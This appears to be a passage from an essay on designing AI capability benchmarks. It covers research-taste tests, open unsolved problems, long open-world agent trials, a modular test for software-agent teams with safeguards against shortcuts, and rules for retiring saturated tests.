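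TasteVal leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to that by showing models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. Experienced researchers agreed with one another's preferences an estimated 77% of the time, and Fable 5's choices matched theirs 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error around 60% is about ten points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. The answers counted as correct are also opinions, since nobody had carried out the proposals to see which worked. But the result is a good reason not to treat skill at experiments as a measure of general research judgement.

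The human baselines were the expensive part of TasteVal. An expert's attempt at a task cost $9,123 on average, including computing, compared with $282 for an attempt by Opus 5.5. If each expert made one attempt, the baselines cost about $219,000. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks for faults.

### Use problems that nobody has solved

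Epoch AI's FrontierMath shows how quickly even very hard questions can become too easy for AI models. In early 2026, Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on its hardest tier. By June, Fable 5 had scored 88% there, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. FrontierMath also has a separate collection of open problems, and a project called First Proof gives AI systems problems from current mathematical research.

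An open problem has no published solution to memorise, and people who have tried to solve it have found it hard. But evaluators can't reuse it after someone publishes a solution, because a later model may have been trained on that solution, and success would no longer show that the model could have found it.

The fairest comparison is therefore to give several models the same new problems on the same day. To compare models across time, evaluators could keep an older model unchanged and run it on each new batch. They would also have to run it without internet access. If it solves two problems in ten in June and four in ten in December, the December batch may be easier, and evaluators should account for that when judging the newer models.

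Batches of ten problems are too small for much precision, though. If one model solves four and another solves six, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 22 points. Larger batches are hard to assemble because mathematicians have to find suitable problems and often check long proofs. Proof-checking programs can reduce the checking work. A model's failure to prove a statement is also hard to interpret, since the statement may be false or impossible to prove.

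### Run a few long jobs in the real world

Ordinary benchmarks become very expensive as tasks get longer. One estimate puts the cost of having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks at over a million dollars. That is at least 3,200 hours of skilled work, which would cost $480,000 at METR's rate of $150 an hour, so the estimate presumably allows for more expensive specialists or failed attempts. The best models can now do about half of the tasks that take people a 40-hour week, so even 32-hour tasks would be too short to find their limit.

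Open-world evaluation avoids that expense by studying a few attempts closely. Kapoor and colleagues use five criteria to recognise it:

- The agent works in a real setting, with live users or services.
- The job would take a person days or weeks and has many connected steps.
- There are few enough tasks for people to study each one.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability in question.
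- Evaluators judge the agent mainly by reading the record of its work.

An evaluation doesn't have to meet all five. Carlini's compiler project counts, for example, although the agents worked in a closed environment.

In the App Store experiment, which cost about $1,000, the agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy and submit the app to Apple. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a crash in the software around the agent. The fifth, the only avoidable one, came when the agent lost track of its credentials. An automatic test might have counted any of the five as a failure of the model.

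Reading the records also revealed behaviour that a pass mark would have hidden. While waiting for Apple's approval, the agent began, without being told to save money, to delegate status checks to other agents and keep shorter notes. This cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing, so the approval was weak evidence of quality.

One success proves that the agent can do the job, but not that it usually will. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could still succeed on its first try. To be 95% confident that the true success rate is above 90%, an evaluator would need 29 successes in a row, which would cost about $29,000.

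Evaluators also can't measure progress simply by repeating the experiment every year, because Apple may change its process and later agents can read about the first attempt online. Such trials may be most useful for discovering what a new form of work requires, so that evaluators can build a repeatable test of it.

### A design for software agents

Suppose an evaluator wants a test of software development that stays useful as the work changes. Existing tests cover single functions, repairs to large projects, work in a terminal, and projects where an agent builds on its own code. A likely next form is a team of agents that maintains a live product for months while users report bugs and request changes. Agents have already worked in teams to build a browser and a compiler, and companies have an obvious reason to let them maintain such products too.

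The evaluator would then list what this work requires that the older tests mostly leave out, and design a separate test for each requirement. Kalaitzidis's last step helps here because in it the evaluator must ask how an agent could pass without the skill.

| New demand | Separate test | How an agent could pass without the skill | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | The tested model assigns and reviews jobs, and the same coding agents do them for every model | Giving everything to one capable agent | Compare the result with one agent working alone on the same budget |
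| Noticing faults that nobody has reported | The evaluator plants known faults in a working product | Flagging almost everything | Deduct points for false alarms |
| Handling unclear requests | The evaluator leaves out a fact that a simulated customer can supply | Asking a question every time | Mix in requests that need no question |
| Keeping old features working | The agent adds features one by one, and the evaluator repeats all the earlier checks | Avoiding any risky change | Give credit only if the new features work too |

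The coding agents are the same for every model, as in TasteVal, so a model can't do well at dividing the work just because it writes better code. The tests are short, so the evaluator can run a reasonable number of them. With 200 planted faults, the evaluator could just about detect the difference between a model that finds 60% of them and one that finds 70%.

Some of the parts should stay useful even if the guess about the next form is wrong. For example, companies might have agents write a new program for each job and throw it away afterwards. Keeping old features working would then matter much less, but agents would still have to deal with unclear requests. If models can't yet do one of the parts at all, fine-tuning them on examples might help predict when they will.

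The evaluator also needs a few full-length trials, in which teams run a real product for several weeks. These are too expensive for precise rankings, but they can show whether the list of demands is complete. If two models do equally well on all four parts but one repeatedly does much better with the real product, the list probably leaves something out. The evaluator can look for the missing demand in the trial records and then build a fifth test to measure it.

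### Decide in advance when to retire it

Changing a test can change the ranking of models that haven't changed. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes how this happened in Artificial Analysis's index. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 points to 61. Four days later, the firm removed GPQA Diamond, which had become saturated, and added new tests, and the scores became 57 and 55. Three days later, another update left both models at 53. Over the two updates, the firm also raised the share of hidden tests from 20% to 45%.

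Removing a saturated test was sensible, but people who saw only the totals could easily have thought that Astra had caught up. The evaluator of our software test should therefore run about ten models on both the old and new versions before switching. Comparing the two sets of scores would show how much of any change comes from the test.

The evaluator should also set the rule for retiring parts of the test before the first results come in, because a developer whose model does well has a reason to defend the test. One workable rule is to review a part when the five best models' scores on it have been too close to rank for two rounds of releases in a row. If those models pass nearly everything, the evaluator stops using that part to rank them. If they all fail the same tasks, the evaluator repairs any faulty tasks and keeps the rest.

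The evaluator should drop a part of the test if models released at about the same time rank differently on it than in the full-length trials, even if their scores on that part differ clearly. Enough trials must agree to rule out luck. If closing a shortcut lowers a model's score by more than its lead over the next model, the evaluator should withdraw the published ranking until all the models have taken the corrected test.
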